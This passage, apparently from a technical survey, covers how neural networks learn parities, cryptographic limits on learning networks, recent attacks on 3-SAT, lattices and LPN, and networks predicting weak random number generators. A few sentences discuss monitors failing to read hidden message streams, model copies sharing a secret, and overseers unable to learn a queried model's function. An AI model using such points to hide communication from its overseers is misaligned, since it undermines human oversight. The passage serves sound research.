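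Barak and colleagues calculated the average slope of the loss exactly for a unit whose weights start at +1 or −1. With 4 secret positions among 51 bits, the average slope on a relevant weight is about 16 times the slope on an irrelevant one. Both are small compared with the sampling noise of an ordinary batch, but they keep the same direction while the noise averages out. The relevant weights grow steadily, and the loss starts to fall only when they are clearly larger than the rest. For an idealised network, they proved that nearly all the training time passes while the error is still above 49 percent.

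The networks also found the secret set for parities over 3 of 50 bits when 49 percent of the labels were flipped. Gaussian elimination fails with that much noise, so the networks were not using it.

### How close training can get to the limit

Barak and colleagues proved that standard two-layer networks can learn a parity of k out of n bits from about nᵏ⁺¹ examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about nᵏ⁻¹. For 3 out of 50 bits, the number falls from 6.25 million to 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

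The method, sign stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of its slope and ignores slopes below a threshold. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In about half of the units, the gradient's push exactly balances the shrinkage for weights on the secret positions, so those weights keep their starting values. All the other weights shrink toward zero. After a number of steps proportional to k log n, little remains except weights on the secret positions.

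The batch must be large enough that noise doesn't hide the signal. At the start of training, the slope on a relevant weight is about n^(−(k−1)/2), or 1/50 for 3 of 50 bits. The sampling error is about one over the square root of the batch size, so the two are equal at a batch of about 50² = 2,500. This is smaller than the 19,600 in the table because the signal is concentrated in a few weights, which makes it easier to detect than if it were spread over all of them.

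Each example supplies n slopes per unit, so nᵏ⁻¹ examples correspond to about nᵏ queries, the statistical query minimum. Kou and colleagues' result therefore suggests that a better optimiser will not make large parities easy to learn if it still uses only noisy averages. But the theorem relies on a favourable design in which each unit raises its weighted sum to the power k, so whoever builds the network has to know k in advance. In their small experiments, accuracy was 99.7 percent for 2 of 8 bits, 97.8 percent for 3 of 16 and 96.9 percent for 4 of 20.

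According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that standard fully connected networks need at least about nᵏ⁻¹ steps when they receive examples one at a time, but have proved this only under specific assumptions, such as noisy gradients averaged over all the data. Training can require fewer examples if the network is larger and trains for longer. Kou and colleagues list a method that needs only about n examples, but its network is exponentially wide and trains for exponentially many steps.

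More recent work has mostly refined this account. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) modifies the gradient to shorten the flat period, and tests this on parities of 2 out of 400 bits, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. All three problems have fewer than 250,000 candidate secret sets, so the signal was never very small. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses the number of candidates to derive a minimum effective width for the network when gradients are noisy. Below that width, different secret sets give the same all-zero gradients, and training cannot move towards any of them.

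Changing the training data makes a larger difference. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) trained networks on a parity over 5 of 50 bits, which has about 2.1 million possible secret sets. The inputs came from a random walk, in which each input is a slightly altered copy of the one before. Unlike networks trained on independent examples, these networks reached high accuracy on ordinary random inputs with a moderate number of examples. When only one bit changes between two inputs, a change in the label shows that the bit belongs to the secret set. The limits above assume independent, uniformly random inputs, so someone who controls the training data can get around them.

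Writing out intermediate steps can also help. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive a bound on a transformer's error on new inputs. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the parity when the model writes out its steps, but exponentially when it does not.

### What a flat loss curve can and cannot show

Most of Barak and colleagues' training runs looked like failures until shortly before they succeeded. When a network trained on a secret function shows no progress, it is therefore risky to conclude that the network cannot learn it.

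In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and simpler fully connected networks on parities over half of the input bits. With 18 bits and 80,000 training examples, the transformer's accuracy on new inputs was 50.1 percent after 10,000 steps, about what guessing would give, and 100 percent after 100,000 steps.

Repeating examples also helped. When every batch contained fresh examples, the transformer failed to learn parities of 12 bits or more within 10,000 steps. A 12-bit input has only 4,096 possible values, so this can hardly be a limit on what the network could ever learn. The same kind of network learned a 16-bit parity in the same number of steps when it trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 8,000 examples. Paren attributes the difference to slower optimisation on more varied data.

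The 2017 experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues should be read with the same caution. Their network made no visible progress on random parities of about 30 bits "after reasonable time". There are about a billion such parities, so the signal is at most about 1 in 33,000, which is weak, but a much longer run with larger batches might still have detected it. The evidence that large parities are out of reach comes from theory and from how the required computation grows with the number of bits, not from any single flat training curve.

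A better test is to measure how quickly training time rises across several smaller values of n and k. If the time grows as nᵏ, going from a parity of 3 of 50 bits to one of 10 of 100 bits multiplies it by about 8 × 10¹⁴, which turns one second into 25 million years. This extrapolation may still underestimate the time, because Barak and colleagues found that with standard settings the time grew faster at larger n than the small cases suggested.

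Barak and colleagues tracked how far the most-changed weight in a network had moved from its starting value. This distance grew while the loss was still flat, and it behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. An auditor who has only the loss curve could therefore miss a small parity that the network is about to learn, such as the parity of three particular bits out of 50.

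## What cryptography proves about learning, and how firm its assumptions are

The limits on gradient descent apply to learners that receive only noisy averages, so they don't stop Gaussian elimination from learning parity. But if PRFs exist, which nobody has proved, no efficient method can learn them from examples. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted one long-standing assumption about hard problems and weakened others, so it matters which assumption each result uses.

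### Turning a learner into an attack

The proof, which Bogdanov and Rosen give in a few lines, converts any successful learner into an observer that wins the box game from the definition. Suppose an efficient learner sees q examples of a PRF with one-bit outputs and then predicts the output for a new input correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. The observer faces a box that holds either the PRF or a truly random function, and does the following:

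1. It collects the box's outputs for q random inputs and trains the learner on them.
2. It picks a new input and records the learner's prediction.
3. It submits that input to the box and accepts if the output matches the prediction.

If the box holds the PRF, the observer accepts with probability 1/2 + ε. If the box holds a random function, the output for the new input is a fresh coin toss, unrelated to anything the learner saw, so the observer accepts with probability exactly 1/2. Its advantage is therefore

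(1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε

By definition, this advantage must be tiny for every efficient observer, so the learner's edge over guessing must be tiny too.

Even a small edge over guessing would be enough to distinguish the PRF from a random function. If a learner that predicts the PRF correctly 51 percent of the time were tested on 40,000 new inputs, it would get about 20,400 right. Against a random function it would get about 20,000 right, with a standard deviation of 100. An observer who identifies the function as the PRF when the score is above 20,200 would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time in either case.

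The proof treats the learner as a black box, so it applies to every architecture, optimiser and batch size, and to methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as the total computation is efficient. The learner may choose its own inputs, unless the function is only a weak PRF, in which case the proof covers only learners that receive random inputs.

Bogdanov and Rosen also point out that every learning algorithm is a potential attack on PRFs, so anyone who believes an algorithm can learn a certain class of functions should test it on the candidate PRFs in that class.

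Telling a function from a random one can be much easier than predicting its outputs. If a designer puts a 0 in front of every 128-bit output of a PRF, nobody without the key can predict a whole output, but anyone can see that the outputs are not random. A monitor might therefore detect that something is wrong with a stream of messages even when it can't predict or read them.

### Limits of the proof

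The theorem covers only polynomial-time learners, as the security parameter n grows. It does not rule out learning a PRF with a short key, since a computer can try all of the about 10^12 possible 40-bit keys. For a fixed cipher such as AES-128, the theorem gives no numerical bound. Confidence in AES comes from decades of failed attacks and from the size of the key space, about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, too few to try even a trillionth of those keys.

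The proof also assumes that the key is chosen at random and that whoever designs the learner doesn't know it. If the designer knows the key, the starting weights can already contain it, as in the hand-built AES networks, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The same applies to a model whose training data included the key. Two copies of one model share all their weights, so the proof does not show that they lack a common secret.

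Finally, the argument requires PRFs to exist. They would not exist if P equalled NP, which is still an open question. An attacker could then tell a PRF from a random function by efficiently searching for a key that fits the observed outputs. Such a key always exists for a PRF, but almost never exists for a random function once the outputs contain more bits than the key.

Cryptographers usually assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a typical output. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built PRFs from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed, and later work built such generators from any one-way function. PRFs therefore exist exactly when one-way functions do. Bogdanov and Rosen find this remarkable, because a PRF must look random even to an observer who chooses its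 inputs, while a one-way function only has to be hard to invert.

### Shallow networks that are hard to learn

If a class of networks can compute a PRF, no efficient algorithm can learn every network in that class. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key encryption to prove a result of this kind for constant-depth threshold circuits, which are a simplified form of neural network. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits and so produce unlimited pairs of ciphertext and plaintext. A learner that trained on these pairs and could predict the plaintext of new ciphertexts would have broken the encryption. Kearns and Valiant assumed that factoring and similar problems in number theory are hard.

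*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) summarises later results showing that even networks with only two layers are hard to learn. One result holds if it is hard to find the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and another if it is hard to prove random logical formulas unsatisfiable. In these results an adversary chooses which inputs the learner sees, so learning may be hard only on contrived inputs and not on ordinary data.

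To answer the objection, theorists turned to inputs whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even on these inputs, if a problem called learning with rounding (LWR) is hard. LWR is a close relative of learning with errors (LWE). Its key is a secret vector of whole numbers. To compute an output, one multiplies each input number by the matching secret number, adds the products, takes the remainder modulo q and rounds it to one of p coarser values.

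Suppose the secret is (3, 5), q is 16 and p is 4. For the input (2, 7), the sum is 6 + 35 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 16. Multiplying 9 by 4/16 gives 2.25, which rounds to 2. A learner who sees the label 2 knows only that the remainder was 6, 7, 8 or 9. Without the rounding, the learner could easily recover the secret with linear algebra.

The inputs to LWR are whole numbers, so the proof has to convert them into normally distributed ones. Daniely and Vardi introduced the technique in 2021, and it is easiest to follow with bits. An attacker trying to break a function on bits replaces every 1 in each example with a random positive number and every 0 with a random negative one, both drawn from the normal distribution. The result looks exactly like ordinary normal data.

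A network can turn these numbers back into bits except very close to zero, where the true function jumps and the network has to use a steep ramp instead. The construction therefore subtracts a penalty near zero that forces the output to 0. The attacker can correct the labels in the same way without knowing the key, then give the converted examples to the learner. If the learner succeeds, its predictions can be used to predict the original function. Chen and colleagues extended the method to numbers modulo q and needed one fewer layer.

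Under their theorem, a polynomial-time learner would give an algorithm for LWR that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power that grows like a power of log n. The theorem must therefore assume that LWR resists attacks that take slightly more than polynomial time, although Chen and colleagues can reduce this extra requirement. The theorem also applies only to learning with a small error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so it does not rule out learning a rough approximation.

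Starting from parities, they also proved a bound that needs no assumption. Any learner limited to statistical queries needs either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers to learn these networks. The bound applies to noisy gradient descent on the full data, but Daniely and colleagues point out that the statistical query framework does not capture stochastic gradient descent, which processes training points individually. The bound based on LWR covers both methods.

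Chen and colleagues also considered a learner that can request the network's output on any input. An efficient algorithm can recover every network with one hidden layer from such queries. For some larger constant number of layers, no efficient algorithm can recover every network if either the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption or the hardness of LWE holds. An overseer who can query a model freely but cannot inspect its weights therefore has no guarantee of learning what function it computes.

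Networks with three layers remained hard to learn when Daniely and colleagues let an adversary choose the network and then added random noise to all its weights. This result addresses the objection that hard networks with more than one hidden layer might depend on finely tuned weights that would never occur in practice. The objection is based on networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, which are efficiently learnable if their weights are not degenerate. Adding a little random noise almost always removes degeneracy.

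They assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. A local generator computes each output bit from a small, fixed number of seed bits. It applies the same simple rule to every group of seed positions in a long, random, public list. In the learning problem, the seed is the key, a group of positions is the input and the resulting bit is the label. One candidate rule combines a parity with a majority vote, much like the function of Blum and colleagues. Daniely and colleagues report that this candidate has withstood all known attacks.

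| Target network | Inputs | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Uniformly random bits | LWR is hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers | Normal | LWR is hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers, statistical queries only | Normal | None | Chen and colleagues |
| Constant number of layers, learner may query any point | Normal | Diffie–Hellman or LWE is hard | Chen and colleagues |
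| Two layers, noise added to weights | Random bits plus noise | Local generators exist | Daniely and colleagues |
| Three layers, noise added to weights | Normal | Local generators exist | Daniely and colleagues |

Each of these theorems shows that a class contains some networks that no efficient algorithm can learn. None implies that a typical network is hard to learn, and the success of training on images and text suggests that many useful functions can be learned. The theorems matter for networks that somebody built around a secret, and they show that such networks can be very small.

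### Networks designed to imitate other algorithms

The cryptographic results limit every learner equally, so they do not show that gradient descent is worse than other methods. Two results suggest that gradient descent can do as well as other methods if the designer has enough freedom.

Abbe and Sandon proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some algorithm can learn a family of functions in polynomial time, stochastic gradient descent can train a network of polynomial size to learn it almost as accurately, using one example at a time. The network's starting weights do not depend on the particular function it has to learn. The result still holds with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

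The starting weights are far from random, however. They are set up so that training emulates the other algorithm. With one example per step, each update carries information about an individual example, which the network can store and process. Large batches average this information away. For gradient descent with noise of size σ and batches of m examples, Abbe and Sandon proved that

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

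Here C is the cross-predictability of the family, which is close to zero for large parities. J is the sum of the sizes of the steps training would take if the labels were random. If J/σ is 1 and C is negligible, the bound limits accuracy to 51 percent for a batch of 100 million examples. With a batch of one, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The bound also weakens quickly as J grows. If J/σ is 100, the same 51 percent limit requires a batch of 10^16 examples.

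Shafran, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, reached a similar conclusion about attacks on ciphers. Classical attacks examine individual pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, whereas training updates a network using only gradients averaged over its data. Shafran and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only these averages can do everything an attacker who sees the full data can do, with little overhead.

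Their first method extracts the data. The attacker designs a model and a loss so that each gradient query reveals whether no example, exactly one or more than one begins with a given string of bits. Suppose the inputs are 0110, 0111 and 1100. Only one begins with 1, so the attacker can read it off by extending the string one bit at a time. None begins with 00, so the attacker ignores that branch. More than one begins with 011, so the attacker splits that branch into 0110 and 0111. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of examples times the length of an input. For a million examples of 128 bits, that is about 130 million queries, ignoring constant factors.

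These queries depend on earlier answers, which ordinary gradient descent does not allow. Shafran and colleagues therefore built a version that sets the model, loss, starting weights and learning rate in advance, runs plain gradient descent, and recovers the examples from the final weights. It takes somewhat longer but still works for any attack.

This does not contradict the statistical query bounds, because the gradients in Shafran and colleagues' model are exact averages over a fixed dataset. One example in a million changes the average by about one part in a million, and noise can hide a change that small. They leave noisy gradients as an open problem. They acknowledge that they craft the queries carefully and that the setting may not reflect common practice.

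In both papers, the designer already has a working algorithm and builds the network so that training will carry it out. Ordinary training starts from random weights, uses a standard loss and has no such algorithm built in. A claim such as "gradient descent cannot learn parity" therefore needs conditions on the starting weights, the batch size and the noise. The papers give no way to learn a PRF, because the network can only carry out an efficient learner and no efficient learner for a PRF exists. Networks trained to attack LWE and simplified ciphers have far more ordinary designs, so their results have to be judged by experiment.

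### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several of the recent results concern how fast a running time grows. For n = 1,000,000, the polynomial n³ is about 2^60, the quasi-polynomial n^(log n) is about 2^397, the slightly subexponential 2^(n/log n) is about 2^50,000, and the exponential 2^n is 2^1,000,000. The basic definition of a PRF rules out only polynomial-time attacks.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, concerned the logic problem 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for it needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The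 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes time of about

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

and also works when each condition involves any other fixed number of variables.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, producing 14 million output tokens. Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

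The improvement appears slowly as n grows. If we ignore the unknown constant in the exponent, the factor log log n / √(log n) is still 0.97 for a million variables, and it falls to 0.13 only when n reaches 2^10,000.

Theorists had used the ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Fortnow stresses that those problems may still be hard, but the failure of the ETH removes that argument. He also notes that the algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, for example, still take about 2^n steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. None of the learning results in the table assumes the ETH.

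Cryptographers have nevertheless started to use the new algorithm. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, kjfriedo reports that Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum have published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Computing a discrete logarithm means finding a from g^a, and anyone who can do it efficiently can break the Diffie–Hellman assumption in the same group. Naor and Reingold's PRF uses arithmetic modulo a large prime instead of elliptic curves. Mathematicians have known subexponential algorithms for that setting for decades, and designers compensate by using longer numbers.

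### Lattice problems

LWE and LWR belong to lattice cryptography, which has unstructured and structured forms. In unstructured LWE, every equation has fresh random coefficients. Structured versions use algebraic rules to derive many equations from a few random numbers, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster but gives attackers extra structure to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards from the US standards institute NIST that are designed to withstand quantum computers, use a structured form called module lattices.

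In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) discusses in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of structured components, the running time is n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each component. The attack gains most as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components.

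The new algorithm needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that no practical attack exists and advises users of the standards to change nothing for now. However, CIRG expects improvements in the near future and recommends that users choose the highest security level their application can support.

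According to CIRG, Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on the mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen their theoretical foundations. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for their security. The learning results of Chen and colleagues use the unstructured form, in which every input is drawn independently at random.

Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proved that a classical algorithm can distinguish unstructured LWE samples from random ones in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for two ranges of parameters. In one, the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. In the other, the errors are polynomial in n and the modulus is larger. The gain over exponential time is small, since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million. Hu notes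 that the analysis does not apply directly to ML-KEM.

The refutation of the ETH has also led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices. CIRG treats these attacks as separate from Anthropic's work. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes one such attack on a version of LWE whose secrets are made of 0s and 1s. ChatGPT wrote the paper with extensive prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, and the paper presents the attack as an exposition for mathematical review. The attack overtakes existing ones only at sizes too large to estimate.

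### Parity with noise

Learning parity with noise (LPN) involves functions that gradient descent has difficulty learning. Each label is the parity of a secret set of input bits, but a fraction η of the labels are wrong. This noise makes Gaussian elimination fail, and cryptographers conjecture that every other efficient method fails too. Recovering the secret set and telling the labels from coin tosses are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, so if the conjecture is right, no efficient algorithm can do either.

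One simple attack picks n examples, assumes that all their labels are correct and solves the equations. With n = 100 bits and a noise rate of η = 5 percent, this works about once in 170 attempts, so small cases are easy. With 1,000 bits and 10 percent noise, it would take about 6 × 10^45 attempts. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the best running times. Without many examples, the best algorithms take 2^(O(ηn)) time, like the simple attack. An algorithm from 2003 takes 2^(O(n/log n)) but needs a nearly exponential number of examples, and a variant from 2005 takes 2^(O(n/log log n)) with only slightly more than n examples. Cryptographers still build on LPN, although it has been known for two decades that it can be solved in slightly less than exponential time.

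LPN has weaker theoretical support than LWE. An algorithm that solves random LWE instances would also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems, so random LWE instances are hard if those are. Until recently, similar proofs for LPN worked only when the noise rate was very close to one half, which makes the labels almost random. Public-key encryption needs much less noise, about 1/√n for an n-bit secret, or 1 percent when n is 10,000.

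Aggarwal and colleagues extended such a proof to these low noise rates in June 2026. They start with any error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to messages so that a receiver can repair errors, and generate LPN examples by adding up small random selections of its equations. If the examples look random, an LPN solver can use them to correct errors in the code. If they don't, the solver has detected structure in a closely related code called the dual. An efficient LPN solver would therefore succeed at one of these two tasks for every code. The proof assumes that no efficient method can do this, and Aggarwal and colleagues say they know of no independent study of that assumption.

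## Which pseudorandom number generators networks have learned to predict

The proofs about PRFs do not cover the weaker generators that produce many of the random-looking numbers in everyday software. Researchers have trained networks to predict several of these generators, some very accurately, but nobody has shown the same for a sound cryptographic generator.

### Linear congruential generators

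A linear congruential generator (LCG) starts from a number x and applies the same rule over and over:

next x = (a × x + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then it returns to 1. It visits all 16 possible values before repeating, which is the longest period an LCG with this modulus can have.

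The numbers look irregular, but their lower binary digits follow a simple pattern. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2. When the modulus is a power of two and the period is as long as possible, the lowest k bits always repeat every 2^k steps. Someone who has seen the first eight numbers can therefore predict each of the other eight by taking the number eight places earlier and flipping its top bit, so 1 becomes 9, 8 becomes 0 and 11 becomes 3.

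Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from many different LCGs and tested them on values of a and c not used in training. Their weights were fixed during testing, so the models had to infer the rule for each new sequence from the earlier numbers in the input. When the modulus was the same in training and testing, two-layer models reached 100 percent accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. In a harder test where the modulus was also new, a six-layer model trained on 32,768 moduli could predict sequences with moduli up to 2^16, although the target there was only 60 percent accuracy.

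When a model was trained and tested on the same modulus m, the number of earlier outputs it needed grew roughly as m^0.25, so a modulus 16 times larger required twice as many. For moduli not seen in training, the exponent was between 0.24 and 0.33.

Tao and colleagues also found that a one-layer model trained on sequences with a modulus of 2,048 relies on the repeating low bits to make its predictions. Its input consists of whole numbers, but it learned to represent them by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of two, which amounts to writing them in binary. To predict the next number, the model gives most weight to the number 2^k places earlier, where 2^k is the largest power of two that the sequence so far allows. The two numbers share their lowest k bits, so the model copies those and computes the higher bits from several other positions. Accuracy therefore rises in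 steps, at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When the researchers blocked every position except the one with the most weight, the model still copied the low bits correctly but got the high bits wrong.

A model given a sequence with a new modulus first has to estimate that modulus. One of its components picks out the largest number so far, which is usually a little below the modulus. For a sequence with modulus 2,048, the researchers replaced this component's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

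Algebra needs far fewer outputs. In the example, the first three numbers are 1, 8 and 11, so the differences are 7 and 3. Multiplying each difference by a gives the next, modulo 16, so 7a leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. That gives a = 5, and then c = 8 − 5 = 3. Three consecutive numbers are enough for any full-period LCG whose modulus is a known power of two, however large. As with parity, an efficient algebraic method exists, but training found a different, less efficient one.

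### Permuted generators

A permuted congruential generator (PCG) runs an LCG internally but outputs only a scrambled part of the LCG's current number, called the state. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, is a PCG with a 128-bit state.

One type of PCG, given the eight-bit state 10110110, first shifts a copy of the state four places to the right and combines it with the original by XOR. This mixes the upper half into the lower half, which becomes 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101. The generator then drops the upper half. The top two bits of the original state are 10, or 2 in decimal, so it rotates 1101 two places to the right and outputs 0111. Every output bit depends on the top bits of the state, which have the longest period, so the simple pattern in the low bits disappears. A PCG can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, with a 49-bit state,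 whereas an LCG needs 88 bits.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer transformers on three types of PCG and on LCGs that output only their top bits. They used moduli from 2^14 to 2^22, and the model for the largest modulus had 52 million parameters. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, models trained on one type of generator predicted a new sequence almost perfectly after seeing 128 of its outputs. A single model trained on all the types was more than 90 percent accurate after 512 outputs.

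These models had learned a general rule, because they could predict test sequences that used new values of a and c. About a million training sequences were enough, although there are more than 500 million valid pairs of a and c at this size.

In the most extreme test, an LCG with a modulus of 2^16 output only the top bit of each number. Given 256 of these bits, a model predicted the next one with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a small problem by cryptographic standards. There are 2^14 valid multipliers, 2^15 increments and 2^16 starting states, which makes 2^45 possible sequences, or about 35 trillion. The 256 bits are more than enough to identify the right one, and a determined attacker could try them all.

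Tao and Barkeshli describe their tasks as beyond published classical attacks, because those attacks assume the attacker knows the multiplier and modulus. Their networks had less prior knowledge, but they worked on much smaller generators. The classical attack they cite breaks the full 128-bit generator from 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

### What happens as the modulus grows

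For the PCG type in the example, Tao and Barkeshli found that 90 percent accuracy required about ½√m outputs. They measured this for moduli m up to 2^22, and the larger values in the table are extrapolations.

| State size | Outputs needed (½√m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 128 | Measured |
| 20 bits | 512 | Measured |
| 22 bits | 1,024 | Measured |
| 32 bits | 32,768 | Extrapolated |
| 64 bits | 2.1 billion | Extrapolated |
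| 128 bits (NumPy's default) | 9.2 × 10^18 | Extrapolated |

A generator producing a billion outputs per second would take about 290 years to produce the number of outputs in the last row. Going from 22 bits to 128 is a very long extrapolation, and a different architecture or training method might follow another law. But the square root has a plausible explanation. The lower half of the state repeats every √m steps, and after half that many steps all but one of its bits have returned to their earlier values. A model that relies on such repetitions would need about that many outputs, however large m is. Tao and Barkeshli report that accuracy jumps at powers of two, as it does for LCGs, but they did not work out exactly which patterns the models use.

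The law's exponent also depends on the target accuracy. It fell from 0.5 to about 0.33 when the target was a fixed multiple of the accuracy of random guessing instead of 90 percent. Even with the lower exponent, predicting a generator with a 128-bit state would require about 7 × 10^12 outputs, ignoring constants.

Larger moduli also made training harder. With a modulus of 2^20, a model that started from random weights was only 4 percent accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 training steps. Longer training might have succeeded, since a flat loss curve does not prove that learning is impossible. An accuracy of 4 percent is too low to be useful for predicting the sequence, but it is about 40 times the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,024 possible outputs, so an observer with this model would easily win the box game that defines a PRF.

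Training succeeded at this size when the researchers used a curriculum, starting with easier problems. Most of the benefit came from starting with the weights of a model already trained on a modulus of 2^18. It also helped to mix in sequences with a smaller modulus, which made up 1 percent of the data at first and gradually less. In a test with a modulus of 2^18, a small share of sequences with modulus 2^16 improved results even when the model did not learn to predict those easier sequences.

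The internal representations suggest why this works. Models trained on PCGs group the possible outputs by the number and arrangement of their zeros, ignoring rotation, so 00001111 and 00011110 end up together. The same grouping appears at every modulus tested. During training, the representations of the outputs settle before the later layers improve, so a model that starts with good representations skips much of the slow phase.

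This kind of curriculum requires generators that keep the same structure at smaller sizes, and a trainer who can produce data from the smaller versions. It is therefore unavailable to a learner that sees only the outputs of one full-size generator.

### The Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister has a far larger state of 624 32-bit words. It makes each new word from the words 624, 623 and 227 places back. Before outputting a word, it mixes the word's bits with shifts and XORs, a step called tempering. Its period is 2^19937 − 1, which is too long for the sequence to repeat in practice.

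MT19937 is insecure despite its huge state and period. Every step is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, and an attacker can undo the tempering. The Cryptopals exercise *Clone an MT19937 RNG from its output* explains how to do this for 624 consecutive outputs, which reveals the whole state and therefore every later output.

In 2021, Fox-IT's *Cracking Random Number Generators Using Machine Learning Part 2 Mersenne Twister* reported networks that predicted every bit correctly, including on a million words from a new seed. The test was sound, but the researcher had already solved the hardest part of the problem by reading the algorithm and picking out the three relevant words. He then trained one small network to combine those words. He trained a second network to undo the tempering, using internal states that an attacker would not normally see.

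The theory of sparse parities explains why the first network had an easy task. The researcher removed 31 irrelevant bits from its input, leaving 65, and each output bit is the parity of only two or three of them. There are 43,680 ways to choose three bits out of 65, so the bound for parities allows a gradient signal as large as about 1 in 200. If the network had received all 19,968 bits of the state, there would have been about 1.3 trillion ways to choose three, and the signal would have been at most about 1 in a million. Without access to the internal words, the network would also have had to learn longer parities, because tempering mixes the bits.

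Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard (2026), in *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis*, include a network of a similar design in their software. They explain that the network only fits the known algebraic function, still needs 624 outputs and is no faster than the ordinary method, though they list near-perfect prediction by deep learning among the paper's highlights.

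The transformer experiments of Li and Zeng in 2025 are harder to interpret because they measured accuracy on the training data. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on Mersenne Twister outputs reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy. The training data consisted of 256 numbers in the 8-bit case and 4,096 in the others, which a 12-layer transformer can memorise. The 8-bit sequence can't have taught the model the generator's rule, because each word depends on one 624 places earlier and the sequence is shorter than that.

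In a separate test of prediction, Li and Zeng report accuracies between 70 and 80 percent for 8-bit and 12-bit outputs, whereas guessing an 8-bit number succeeds 0.4 percent of the time. This would be remarkable if the model had never seen the test sequences, but they do not describe using separate seeds for the test. They also conclude that the sequences their transformer generates resist prediction. These figures are therefore weak evidence that a transformer can learn the Mersenne Twister from its outputs alone.

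### Why none of these generators is cryptographic

A cryptographic generator has to withstand an attacker who knows the algorithm and lacks only the seed or key. The generators that networks have learned to predict all fail this test, even against attacks that use no machine learning. For example, NCC Group's *Cracking Random Number Generators Using Machine Learning Part 1 xorshift128* notes that four consecutive outputs are enough to predict xorshift128, another fast generator built from shifts and XORs.

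| Generator | What a conventional attack needs | What trained networks have done |
|---|---|---|
| LCG, modulus a known power of two | 3 outputs | 100 percent accuracy up to 2^32 |
| xorshift128 | 4 outputs | Every bit correct, given the last four outputs |
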